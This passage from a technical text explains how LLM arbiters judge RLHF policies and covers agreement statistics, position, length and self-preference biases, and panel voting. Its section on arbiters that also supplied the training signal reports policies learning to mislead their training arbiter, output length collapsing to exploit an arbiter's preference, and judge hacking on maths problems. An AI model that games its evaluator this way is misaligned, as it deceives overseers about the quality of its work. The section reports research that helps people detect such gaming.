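Developers can test any of these remedies by including outputs with known errors in the evaluation. The important comparison is how often raters accept wrong outputs from the starting model versus the policy, on questions both models got wrong. With 100 wrong outputs from each, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 7 points. A sample this size can detect a rise from 41% to 65%, but could easily miss a rise of 10 points.

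## LLM arbiters: procedure and agreement with people

Comparing each of 20 checkpoints with their starting model on 500 prompts takes 10,000 comparisons. At five minutes each, people would need more than 800 hours. An LLM arbiter can make the same comparisons for less than $200, so a developer can use one throughout training and keep human raters for the most important decisions.

The arbiter is usually a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions. Unlike a reward model, it needs no training on the project's own preference pairs, and it compares the two outputs directly instead of scoring each separately.

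### From one prompt to a win rate

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) used GPT-4 to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The prompt contained a post, two summaries labelled A and B, and the question of which summary better covered the most important points without irrelevant details. It also stated that a good summary is precise and concise. GPT-4 had to write a one-sentence comparison and then, on a new line, the letter of the better summary.

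In one post, a 22-year-old man is about to propose to his girlfriend and is too anxious to sleep. The DPO policy's summary included this and his question about how to relax. The PPO policy's summary was similar but ended with a confusing remark about wanting to sleep "tonight (and the night before)". GPT-4 chose the DPO summary and explained that it conveyed the man's anxiety and his goal more concisely. Software then reads the letter in GPT-4's reply that identifies the chosen summary and records a win for the model that wrote it, or an error if the reply contains no valid letter.

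Chat answers need broader criteria. The prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It tells the arbiter to ignore the answers' order and length, and it allows a tie as well as a win for A or B.

The arbiter then judges the same pair in the opposite order, because its first verdict may depend on which output came first. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred whichever answer came first, and each time it explained that the winner was more detailed. Both explanations sound reasonable, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a verdict is reliable.

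Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the arbiter prefers the same answer in both orders, and they treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. Suppose an arbiter compares a policy with its starting model on ten prompts:

| Number of pairs | Choice with the policy first | Choice with the policy second | Result for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Policy | Policy | Win |
| 2 | Starting model | Starting model | Loss |
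| 3 | Policy | Starting model | Tie |
| 1 | Starting model | Policy | Tie |

The policy's win rate would be 70% if it always came first and 50% if it always came second. With both orders, it has four wins, two losses and four ties. Counting a tie as half a win gives 60%, which is also the average of the two single-order results. Leaving out the ties gives 67%.

These 20 verdicts come from only ten pairs, so they aren't 20 independent tests. With 400 pairs in the same proportions, the 95% interval would be 60% plus or minus 3.7 points. The same 800 arbiter calls could instead cover 800 pairs, each judged once in a random order, with a margin of 3.4 points. The DPO team randomised the order this way. Judging each pair once is slightly more precise in this example if there are enough prompts, but it doesn't show which verdicts depend on the order, as judging both orders does.

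### Reference answers and single scores

For some questions, the arbiter needs the correct answer to judge the responses. In one of Zheng's examples, a customer buys books costing $100, $90 and $90. One response gave the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 worked through the sum, got $295 and judged the second response correct. When it solved the problem without seeing the responses, it got the right total, $280.

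Zheng and colleagues tested three prompts on ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Asking it to solve the problem before judging reduced this to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then adding that solution to the judging prompt as a reference answer, reduced it to 3. The improvement is large, although the test is small. GPT-4 uses the reference to check the answer, so an answer can do well without sharing the reference's wording, which it would need to do with ROUGE.

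An arbiter can also score each answer separately, for example from 1 to 10. This is convenient for comparing many models, since 20 checkpoints form 190 pairs but need only 20 sets of scores. But single scores can miss small differences between two answers, and they may change more than pairwise verdicts when the developer switches arbiters.

### Google Cloud's AutoSxS

AutoSxS, short for automatic side-by-side, is a ready-made version of the pairwise procedure. As Google Cloud's *Run AutoSxS pipeline to perform pairwise model-based evaluation* explains, it handles summarisation and question answering. A developer supplies prompts and either two models or two sets of existing outputs. For summaries, the arbiter applies four criteria:

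- **Follows instructions:** does the summary reflect what the prompt asked for?
- **Grounded:** does it contain only information from the source text and the instruction?
- **Comprehensive:** does it capture the key details?
- **Brief:** does it avoid being wordy, flowery or too terse?

Developers can't change the arbiter's instructions, so its criteria may differ from those their labellers followed. Its 4,096-token input limit is more than enough for a typical Reddit post but too small for a long report.

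For each prompt, AutoSxS returns a choice (Model A, Model B or an error, but never a tie), a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an explanation. It then calculates each model's win rate. A developer can test for order effects by swapping the two sets of outputs and running the job again.

Google Cloud recommends about 100 examples and notes that returns tend to diminish beyond 400. As with human comparisons, 100 examples can be enough to detect a large improvement over the starting model, but even 400 are rarely enough to tell two similar checkpoints apart. An arbiter's comparisons cost much less than people's, so there is little reason to stop at 400 if more prompts are available.

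If the developer also supplies human choices, AutoSxS reports how well the arbiter matches them. Suppose people and the arbiter both judge 100 pairs:

| | People chose A | People chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter chose A | 48 | 12 |
| Arbiter chose B | 10 | 30 |

AutoSxS would report these four counts along with:

- **Accuracy**, the agreement rate: (48 + 30)/100 = 78%
- **Precision**, the share of the arbiter's choices of A that match people's: 48/60 = 80%
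- **Recall**, the share of people's choices of A that the arbiter also made: 48/58 = 83%
- **F1**: 81%
- **Cohen's kappa**: 0.55, since 51.6% agreement would occur by chance

Precision, recall and F1 depend on which model the developer happened to call A. If the names were swapped, F1 would be 73%, although every verdict would be the same. Accuracy and kappa wouldn't change, so they summarise agreement better.

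In this example, Model A's win rate is 60% according to the arbiter and 58% according to people. The rates are close even though the arbiter and people disagree on 22 pairs, because the disagreements nearly cancel out. The arbiter prefers A in 12 of those pairs and B in the other 10.

AutoSxS still appears to be available, but Google now promotes other tools. In September 2026, Google Cloud still had instructions for it under Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which replaced Vertex AI, though the examples use text-bison, a much older model. AutoSxS is not on Google Cloud's July 2026 list of Vertex AI features due to shut down or its August list for generative AI.

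However, Google Cloud's *Gen AI evaluation service overview* doesn't include AutoSxS among its methods. It recommends "adaptive rubrics", in which a language model writes pass-or-fail tests for each prompt and checks outputs against them. If the prompt asks for an optimistic four-sentence summary of an article, the tests might check whether the output summarizes that article, has four sentences and stays optimistic. An output that passes two of the three scores 66.7%. Separate tests make failures easier to diagnose, but two summaries can pass every test even if people would clearly prefer one of them.

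The newer service also lets developers write their own criteria and choose the arbiter, according to Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* (July 2026). This makes it a better option for a team that wants the arbiter to follow its labellers' instructions.

### MT-Bench and GPT-4 in 2023

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench to test whether arbiters agree with people. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, covering eight areas such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. The agreement rates for the first questions were:

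| | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Two random raters | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 predicted a person's choice at least as well as another person did. An LLM arbiter, like a good reward model, can do this by picking the option most people prefer.

But the 85% figure is too optimistic for RLHF. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, so many pairs had an obvious winner. GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs, but only about 70% of the time on the most evenly matched ones. Agreement is likely to be closer to 70% when comparing a policy with its starting model, or two late checkpoints with each other.

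Zheng and colleagues also showed people GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had probably missed something that GPT-4's explanation mentioned. But a well-written explanation can persuade people of something false, so these figures are only moderate evidence that GPT-4 was right.

### A check on RLHF summaries

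The DPO study is closer to an RLHF developer's situation. It compared summaries from three models with those of a PPO policy at temperature zero. The judges were GPT-4 and 25 volunteers, who were current or recent Stanford students and visitors. The study tried the concise prompt described above and a simpler one that asked only which summary better covered the important points.

| Model compared with the PPO policy | Win rate, people | Win rate, simple prompt | Win rate, concise prompt | Agreement with people, simple / concise | Agreement between people |
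|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO policy | 58% | 47% | 54% | 70% / 67% | 65% |
| Supervised model | 43% | 27% | 32% | 77% / 79% | Not measured |
| PPO policy at temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 12% | 86% / 85% | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and with either prompt it ranked the three models in the same order as people did. But in the closest comparison, GPT-4 slightly preferred PPO to DPO with the simple prompt, while with the concise prompt it preferred DPO, as the volunteers did. When the prompt didn't mention concision, GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

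The simple prompt agreed with people more often than the concise prompt (70% compared with 67%), but it gave a less accurate win rate for DPO. If all the figures in that row come from the same comparisons, GPT-4 with the simple prompt went against people's choice of DPO in about 20% of comparisons and against their choice of PPO in only 10%. With the concise prompt, these figures were about 18% and 15%, so more of the disagreements cancelled out in the win rate.

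Even with the concise prompt, the LLM arbiter's win rate for the supervised model was 11 points below the human win rate, despite 79% agreement. A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee an accurate win rate, so it helps to report both. The samples are small (122 to 272 human judgements per row), so the four-point gap for DPO could be chance. The 11-point gap for the supervised model is harder to explain by chance.

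### Twenty-one arbiters in 2026

A much larger test comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 arbiters made by nine companies. All the arbiters ran at temperature zero, with built-in reasoning switched off or limited where possible, so the results may understate what the best models can do. The study used three benchmarks:

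- **MT-Bench:** 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, including ties
- **JudgeBench:** 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively better, for example in maths or coding
- **RewardBench:** 2,981 pairs with one preferred and one rejected answer

On MT-Bench, LLM arbiters' raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. But with 85% raw agreement, that level of chance agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, well above the reported range.

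Most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa seems to come from ties. The raw agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement on all comparisons, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4. If both figures left out ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

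The other two benchmarks support this explanation, because their labels don't include ties. If chance agreement on a choice between two answers is 50%, correcting for it should lower the figure by 100 minus the agreement rate:

| Benchmark | Average raw agreement | Expected gap from chance alone | Actual average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
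| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

Chance accounts for nearly all of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench, but less than half of it on MT-Bench. An arbiter can be good at picking winners but poor at recognising when people see no difference. Agreement of 85% does not mean that an arbiter is only about half as good as it looks.

People don't do much better than the 2026 arbiters on this measure. The same calculation on Zheng's figures gives a kappa of 0.45 between two people on the first questions and 0.50 on the follow-ups. The arbiters' low kappas on MT-Bench may therefore mostly reflect how much people disagree about these answers.

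### Why the best arbiter depends on the task

The ranking of arbiters by kappa changed substantially between benchmarks:

| Arbiter | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1st (0.51) | 2nd (0.84) | 1st (0.90) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2nd (0.49) | 1st (0.88) | 4th (0.88) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3rd (0.49) | 13th (0.55) | 12th (0.83) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5th (0.47) | 20th (0.28) | 17th (0.77) |
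| GPT-oss 120B | 12th (0.44) | 6th (0.69) | 3rd (0.88) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17th (0.43) | 5th (0.72) | 10th (0.83) |

Eleven of the 21 arbiters moved at least four places between two of the benchmarks, partly because the MT-Bench scores are close together. Neighbouring arbiters differ by an average of 0.007, while the standard error of each kappa is about 0.015. The difference between 5th and 17th place is only 0.035, so the exact order means little.

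The changes on JudgeBench are too large to be noise. Llama 3.3 70B matched people's preferences on MT-Bench about as well as the leading arbiters, with 84% raw agreement, but it identified the better answer in only 66% of the JudgeBench pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 identified it in 96%. Predicting which answer people like is evidently a different skill from working out which answer is correct.

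A developer should therefore test arbiters on the kind of task the policy performs. For Reddit summaries, a few hundred human choices between the policy's own outputs would be more informative than any of these rankings. For a policy that answers maths questions, JudgeBench is a better guide than MT-Bench.

### Using an arbiter at every checkpoint

An LLM arbiter predicts what people would choose if they followed the instructions in the prompt. The arbiter, like human raters, should therefore get the same criteria as the labellers whose preferences RLHF optimised.

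An arbiter that predicts raters well will also repeat their mistakes, such as accepting a confident but false answer. Adding a reference answer to the prompt can help the arbiter judge correctness, but it may then agree less often with people who didn't see the reference.

The main advantage of an arbiter is its low cost. Judging 20 checkpoints on 500 prompts in both orders takes 20,000 calls. If each call uses 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, this would cost about $4 with GPT-oss 120B and $150 with Claude Opus 4.6 at the April 2026 list prices that Norman and colleagues give. The cheaper model may still be a good choice, since it came third on RewardBench.

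This makes it practical to plot an arbiter's win rate alongside the reward curve. The DPO paper similarly used GPT-4 to track win rates on chat prompts during training, at several sampling temperatures. Each checkpoint should answer the same prompts and be compared with the same opponent, so that changes in the win rate come from the policy.

The arbiter and its prompt should also stay the same. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, which could shift the win rate even if the policy hasn't changed. Saving outputs from an early checkpoint and judging them again at the end of the run would reveal such a shift. An open-weight arbiter avoids the problem because the developer can keep a fixed copy.

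## Biases of LLM arbiters

An arbiter's random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%, as careless human choices do. A bias can pull it in either direction, and judging more prompts won't correct it. Researchers have mostly studied three biases, in which the arbiter favours an output because of its position, its length or the model that wrote it.

### Position bias

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing 21 arbiters every pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders, so an unbiased arbiter should choose the first answer half the time. The distance from an even split ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which, taken literally, means Qwen chose one position 69% of the time.

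A model's brand or release date is only a rough guide to its bias. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 both scored 0.004, but the slightly newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, although the larger model in its family had the lowest bias of all.

Asking an arbiter the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal position bias, because an arbiter that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two highest scores for repeating their verdicts, 0.992 and 0.988 out of 1, and also the two highest position biases. Repeatability is also weak evidence of agreement with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small arbiters scored 300 answers three times each. One gave the same score all three times on 97% of the answers and the other on 92%, but their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with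 the average human rating.

A second measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order does. It often rises on harder questions:

| Arbiter | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
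| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |

If there are no ties, position bias cannot exceed half the flip rate. For example, an arbiter that picks the first answer in both orders on 20% of pairs and is consistent on the rest has a flip rate of 20%. It chooses the first answer in 60% of its judgments, so its position bias is 0.10. Qwen 3 8B exceeds this limit on MT-Bench, with a position bias of 0.192 and a flip rate of 18.9%. Ties may be the reason, because an unbiased arbiter that calls 10% of pairs ties will choose the first answer only 45% of the time, which gives a measured bias of 0.05. The flip rates are therefore a safer guide to how much order matters.

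The order of the answers can matter much more than in this table. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used open-weight models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) to judge answers to 194 prompts. Swapping the order reversed 55.4% of verdicts overall and 78.8% of Gemma's, whereas tossing a coin would reverse 50%. The first answer won 77.8% of the time, almost exactly the share expected if every reversed verdict favoured whichever answer came first.

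Judging both orders stops position bias from favouring either model, but a pair counts as a tie if its verdict reverses when the order is swapped. Suppose a policy would win 65% of comparisons with an unbiased arbiter, and 55.4% of verdicts reverse regardless of quality. The measured win rate will be 0.554 × 50% + 0.446 × 65% = 57%. Showing each pair once in a random order gives the same result on average. Both methods make a real improvement look smaller, so the developer needs more prompts to detect it.

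*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight arbiters on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs. More accurate arbiters had lower flip rates, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and flip rate. The flip rate was 32.0% for the weakest arbiter, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 11.7% and 14.7% for four MiniMax models.

Software can also create a position bias. In a separate experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of arbiters debated, and the code counted any first-round reply it couldn't parse as a vote for A. Logging these replies as errors avoids the problem.

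### Length bias

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For each arbiter, they calculated the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, and a correlation of 0.01 would explain 0.01% of the variance. By contrast, they report that in work from around 2023, length explained 20–40% of the variance.

This result is surprisingly close to zero. Chang and colleagues found that people often prefer longer chat answers, so an arbiter that agrees with people more than 80% of the time should usually show some correlation with length, even if it judges only quality. The way the calculation combined the two orders may explain this. If it recorded which position won but didn't swap the lengths along with the answers, any preference for length would mostly cancel out. Norman and colleagues warn that they used one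 prompt and one measure, and they don't claim that length bias has disappeared.

A raw correlation also can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the extra content in a longer answer. Adding harmless padding to an answer is a better test, because the useful content stays the same. Yang and colleagues did this on LLMBar and measured a length bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The stronger arbiters were less biased, but the effect was still easy to detect.

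Another approach is to control for content statistically. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed researchers' votes on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Their regression controlled for the number, variety and age of the citations and for how much of each answer's content was unique. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B still strongly preferred longer answers, while the researchers showed no significant preference for length. Skywork, the only one of the four arbiters trained specifically as a reward model, had a negligible length preference.

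Telling the arbiters not to favour length barely helped. The extra instruction changed at most 3% of any arbiter's verdicts.

Arbiters may also rely on length when judging other qualities. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), arbiters' ratings of how verbose a model was correlated at 0.87 with the length of its responses, compared with 0.44 for human raters. This suggests that the arbiters' ratings depended less than people's on whether the words were necessary, though it doesn't show that the arbiters preferred long responses.

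Length bias seems smaller in stronger arbiters, but it is not solved. A developer can test an arbiter by padding a few hundred of the policy's outputs and having the arbiter compare each padded version with the original. If the padded versions win more than half of the comparisons, excluding ties, the arbiter is biased toward longer outputs.

### Preference for its own text

Self-preference means that an arbiter favours its own output more than the output's quality justifies. A high win rate for its own outputs doesn't prove this, because they may really be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns that developers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a highly capable arbiter must be objective.

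One way to measure an arbiter's bias toward its own answers is to compare its scores with an outside standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" score for each answer from the arbiter's score. Suppose an arbiter gives its own answers an average of 8.2 and another model's answers 7.0. If the gold scores are 7.9 and 7.0, the bias is 0.3 points, and the other 0.9 points of the 1.2-point gap reflect a real difference in quality.

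Even then, an arbiter may choose its own wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions that the arbiter had got wrong and measured how strongly it favoured its own answer over a better one. They then repeated the measurement with another model's wrong answer to the same question in place of the arbiter's. They count only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

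| Arbiter and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B accepted its own mistakes on more than a third of these questions, but it was just as likely to accept mistakes it had not made. Without the control, its errors would have looked like self-preference. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. Several larger models still showed a substantial bias with the control, although the two largest differences in the table come from only 58 and 50 questions. On subjective tasks, other language models decided which answer was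 better, so the standard for comparison may itself be biased.

Asking the arbiter to reason before choosing reduced self-preference in some cases, but tended to increase it for the Qwen models.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with ten newer arbiters. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly all the other arbiters rated those selections highly too. After controlling for quality and leaving out two arbiters that barely distinguished good work from bad, the study found no sign of self-preference. A separate analysis of all ten arbiters also found no significant effect, though the arbiters varied considerably.

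### Preference for related models

RLHF developers rarely use the policy as the arbiter, but they may well use a model from the same family. Awuni and colleagues tested this case with two sizes of model from each of four families, so that no arbiter judged its own answers. Each family's arbiter judged every pairing of the four families' answers.

It would be natural to compare the Qwen arbiter's support for Qwen answers with its support for the other families' answers. By that measure, Qwen has a bias of 16 points and Yi has none. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so this mostly measures quality. Awuni and colleagues instead looked at one family's answers at a time and compared the arbiters:

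| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's arbiter | Average support from the other three | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Answer quality is the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the arbiter. The average difference, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard that uses an LLM arbiter. The effect did not shrink when the team controlled for human judgements of the answers, although the two annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the items they labelled.

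Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. On average, the arbiters gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens of other families' text. Accounting for this difference reduced the effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it.

An arbiter's bias toward its own model family should mostly cancel when it compares a policy with its starting model, because both belong to the same family. The bias matters more when the two models come from different families. For example, neither a Llama nor a Gemma arbiter is a good choice for comparing a Llama policy with a Gemma model.

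Shared training data can create a similar problem between models from different families. A developer might fine-tune a Llama model on answers written by a GPT model, then use that GPT model as the arbiter. Awuni and colleagues call this overlap preference leakage and distinguish it from the effect they measured. The overlap can also occur when the arbiter has been trained on outputs from the model it judges. *Beyond the Surface* identifies the style of the text and the arbiter's post-training data as influences on self-preference, so an arbiter from a different family isn't necessarily neutral.

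### Human summaries against generated ones

Arbiters may also favour machine-written text, whichever model wrote it. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected over 94,000 judgments in which nine small arbiters (1 to 12 billion parameters) compared a human summary with a generated one. The team used only human summaries of about 100 words, asked the models for the same length and showed each pair in both orders, counting a choice only if the arbiter made it both times.

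The arbiters rarely chose the human summary. They preferred the generated one most often when it shared few words with the human one, as measured by an average of ROUGE and BLEU scores. All but the smallest arbiter followed this pattern, even for summaries written by a model with 1 billion parameters. As the overlap increased, the arbiters' choices depended more on the order of the summaries. For example, Mistral 7B consistently chose the generated summary less than 25% of the time when the overlap score was above 0.5.

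The last result isn't surprising. To get high-overlap summaries, the team asked models to rephrase the human summary while keeping its long phrases. Any rater would struggle to choose between two such similar texts.

The preference at low overlap is less clearly a bias, because the arbiters may sometimes have been right. Nobody rated the quality of these summaries, and about half of the articles came from CNN/DM, whose human-written highlights Stiennon's labellers liked less than the first three sentences of the article. The study's best evidence of bias is that the arbiters often preferred summaries by the 1-billion-parameter model, which seem unlikely to be better than the human ones that often. Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work also suggests that the bias is real.

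This matters when an arbiter compares the policy's outputs with human references, a common RLHF test. Suppose the policy's ROUGE score falls during training while its win rate against the references rises. The summaries may have improved, as they did in the Reddit project, or they may have become more typical of machine writing. Comparing the policy with its starting model avoids part of this problem, since a machine wrote both outputs.

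### Why a panel adds less than its size suggests

Taking a majority vote among several arbiters can reduce errors if the arbiters make different mistakes. If three arbiters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from one arbiter add little because their errors are strongly correlated. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between errors was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for the MiniMax models. Under the formula for repeated human ratings, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.3 at a correlation of 0.7.

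Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. The models may find the same questions difficult, and they all received the same prompt. High agreement within a panel can be misleading because arbiters that share a bias will agree. Judging each pair of responses in both orders doesn't remove a shared preference for a certain style either.

A mixed panel is more useful against family preference. If a panel has one Llama arbiter and one Qwen arbiter, each gives a small advantage to its own family, and the two advantages partly cancel when Llama and Qwen models compete. A Yi model competing with either of them would have no arbiter from its own family to offset its opponent's advantage. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel that represented all four families equally changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes.

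### Changing the arbiter or its prompt

A newer or larger arbiter isn't always more accurate. When Yang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar and from 63% to 69% on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, but went from 78% to 77% on PandaLM, another set of human preferences. Moving from one MiniMax release to the next produced no reliable gain on any of the pairwise datasets.

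Win rates can change with the choice of arbiter even when accuracy doesn't. In the family comparison above, replacing the Qwen arbiter with the average of the other three lowers support for the same Qwen answers from 62% to 54%.

The prompt can matter as much. In the DPO study, asking GPT-4 to value concision changed whether the DPO or PPO policy won. Hou and colleagues found that asking arbiters to reason step by step before answering changed up to 16% of their verdicts. A model's win rate would rise by 16 points if all of those changes favoured it, but wouldn't move if they were evenly divided.

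It therefore makes sense to run the main comparison with two or three reasonable prompts and report the range. Choosing the prompt that gives the policy the highest win rate would be another way of optimising the score.

### When the arbiter also supplied the training signal

People usually supplied the preferences in the RLHF runs described so far, but many developers now use an LLM arbiter to label preference pairs or score outputs directly. If the same arbiter then evaluates the policy, the policy's win rate measures much the same thing as the training reward. Any bias the policy learned to exploit will also raise its score on new prompts, so testing on them won't reveal the problem.

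A small experiment from November 2026 shows how this happens. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried to make a 0.6B model's Chinese essays sound less like machine writing. The arbiter, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared pairs of the model's essays, and Qian used the arbiter's choices as preference pairs for DPO. The same arbiter then compared the tuned model with the original.

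With 89 training pairs, the tuned model won 18 comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4, a win rate of 83%. Some of the improvement was clearly real, since a measure of repetition fell from 0.114 to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, barely changed, from 49.8% to 49.0%. But the median essay shrank from 237 characters to 151, although the prompt asked for about 300. When Qian counted only comparisons between essays of similar length, the win rate was 77%.

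The arbiter chose the shorter essay in 68% of its consistent verdicts. DPO training on 240 pairs made this moderate preference much stronger, and the median output length fell to 75 characters. Qian rejected the model because it failed a length check, without measuring its win rate. Balancing the lengths in the training data didn't solve the problem.

Training worked better with an added loss term that kept the probability of the preferred essays high. The median length recovered to 156 characters according to the paper's table, or 213 according to its text, and the win rate against the original was 77%. The evaluation covered only 24 pairs from eight prompts and didn't establish whether people agreed with the arbiter. The collapse in length is much stronger evidence than the exact win rates.

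Using a separate arbiter for the final test can expose this kind of failure. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned small Qwen3 arbiters to imitate the scores of a stronger one, GPT-oss 120B. They used the small arbiters to train policies with GRPO and the strong one to test them. When the small arbiters scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the arbiter that trained them, while their scores from GPT-oss 120B fell. Larger training arbiters delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

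Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one policy trained with a small arbiter that reasoned before scoring, and found that the policy had learned to mislead the arbiter instead of doing what the user asked. They saw the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected. Such arbiters had seemed to solve the problem because the policies' scores rose with both the training arbiter and GPT-oss 120B. Rewriting GPT-oss 120B's instructions to warn against the strategy didn't work.

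The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, which uses different prompts and a different arbiter, GPT-4.1. The policy, an 8B model, scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general prompts, but a later policy, trained with an arbiter that compared outputs in pairs, scored 86.2% on them.

Measuring how well the training arbiters agreed with GPT-oss 120B, a standard test, would not have predicted these results. A 14B arbiter without reasoning and a 4B arbiter with reasoning agreed with it about equally well (0.88 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect), yet they produced very different policies. The difference seems to come from training the reasoning arbiters on GPT-oss 120B's own reasoning, which in effect let the policy practise on a close imitation of its evaluator. Without that step, policies again did well only with the arbiter that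 trained them.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-oss 120B both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that an unrelated arbiter would lack. But arbiters from different families can share weaknesses too. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on school maths problems, using an arbiter that had no reference answers. The arbiter accepted a growing share of the solutions while their accuracy stayed flat, and arbiters from other families made the same mistakes.

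Some researchers now reserve one arbiter for evaluation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains policies with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-oss 20B and tests them with GPT-oss 120B. The separation is better with Qwen2.5-3B, since the two GPT-oss models are from the same family.

A developer who trains on an arbiter's preferences should therefore test with an unrelated arbiter and also track measures that don't depend on an arbiter, such as length, repetition or accuracy on questions with known answers. In these experiments, counting characters and having a person read the outputs revealed failures that an arbiter's score did not show or could have hidden.

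## Correcting an LLM arbiter with human labels

A developer can correct the win rate from an LLM arbiter without knowing whether the arbiter's bias comes from length, position or something nobody has thought of. People judge a random sample of the pairs that the arbiter judged, which shows how often the arbiter is wrong in each direction. The developer can then use these error rates to adjust the win rate on all the other pairs.

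### How an arbiter with 78% agreement picks the wrong winner

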